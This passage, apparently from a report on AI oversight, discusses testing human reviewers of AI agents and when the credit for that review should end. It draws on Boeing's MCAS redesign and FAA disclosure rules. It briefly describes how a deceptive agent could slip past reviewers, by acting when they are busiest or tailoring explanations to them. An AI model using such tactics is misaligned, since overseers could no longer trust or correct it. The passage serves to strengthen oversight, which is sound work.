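Tests on ordinary days will also rarely coincide with a breakdown in the monitoring. To find out whether anyone would notice an outage like that of Anthropic's biology classifiers, a company has to simulate one, for example by withholding a day's alerts from reviewers while a separate team monitors those alerts.

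An agent that is trying to deceive its overseers is harder to imitate. It might act when reviewers are busiest, or tailor its explanation to a particular reviewer. Staff can plant errors that use these tactics, but a more capable model may find better ones. The measured rate should therefore count as evidence about mistakes and the deceptions that staff tried, but not about deception in general.

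### When the credit should end

A test result describes one system at one time. In 2016 Boeing changed MCAS to work at lower speeds and gave it more power to move the stabiliser. Pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator, and Boeing left the hazard's classification unchanged. But Boeing did not repeat its analysis of single and multiple failures because it had decided that the new design did not require this.

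FAA's *N 8110.120* explains that US law now requires the regulator to make manufacturers disclose any design or analysis change that would materially alter what they submitted earlier. Under the 2024 guidance, a manufacturer that modifies an aircraft must at least assess how the change affects the existing safety assessment, though it may conclude that the old assessment still applies. An AI company could adopt the same minimum, but someone outside the product team should decide whether the old assessment still applies, since Boeing's own engineers decided that the MCAS redesign needed no new failure analysis.

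Some changes should end the credit automatically, until the company has tested again:

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| A new model | It makes different errors and may show reviewers less of its reasoning |
| More autonomy | The agent can take actions that the test did not include, or act with fewer pauses |
| More than 10 percent more requests per reviewer | Reviews get shorter or start later |
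| Fewer reviewers than in the test | The remaining reviewers have more to do and may lack the same skills |
| More missed errors than the test allowed | The failure rate may be higher than the company claimed |

The 10 percent limit is a judgement, but small changes matter when reviewers are already busy. By the queueing formula used earlier, 12.5 percent more requests would raise the average wait for a reviewer who is busy 80 percent of the time from 8 minutes to 18. Losing one reviewer in ten instead would raise it to 16.

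If a company earned full credit with 29 clean trials, one missed error afterwards should suspend that credit. The company should find out why the reviewer missed the error, fix the cause and start a new run. Its earlier successes shouldn't count towards the new run, because they came from a safeguard that it has since changed. If the planned test allowed for two misses in 61 trials, the third miss ends the credit. These rules would suspend the credit fairly often even for good reviewers, so a company may prefer to claim a factor of 3 or 5 that it can keep.

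While the credit is suspended, the company can still use the agent if other safeguards are sufficient, or if it restores the permissions and workload under which the reviewers passed. With a new model, it could make the agent wait for approval before every serious action and test reviewers for two weeks before relying on them. Companies that rent a model may not know when the developer updates it, so their contracts should require notice of any change, as the aviation law does for aircraft.

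AI developers now state some limits on how long their safety arguments remain valid, mostly based on dates or model capabilities. Each Anthropic risk report covers the models the company has on a given date, until the next report replaces it a few months later. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind relies on a margin between an alert threshold and the dangerous level. If a model stays below the threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next scheduled test won't reach the dangerous level either.

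*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* argues that this assumption needs support. Some abilities that would undermine DeepMind's safety case, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, also make a product more useful, so developers are working to improve them. The reviewers want developers to justify how long a safety case will stay valid and to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. Reid and colleagues similarly note that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not last.

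Those conditions would not catch a company that kept the same model and halved its review team, so a limit on human credit has to cover the reviewers as well. Based on the 60-error test above, the company might claim a factor of 3.3 against wrong payments and deletions for the next three months, provided that the model and permissions stay the same, there are at least ten reviewers, and requests don't exceed 240 an hour.
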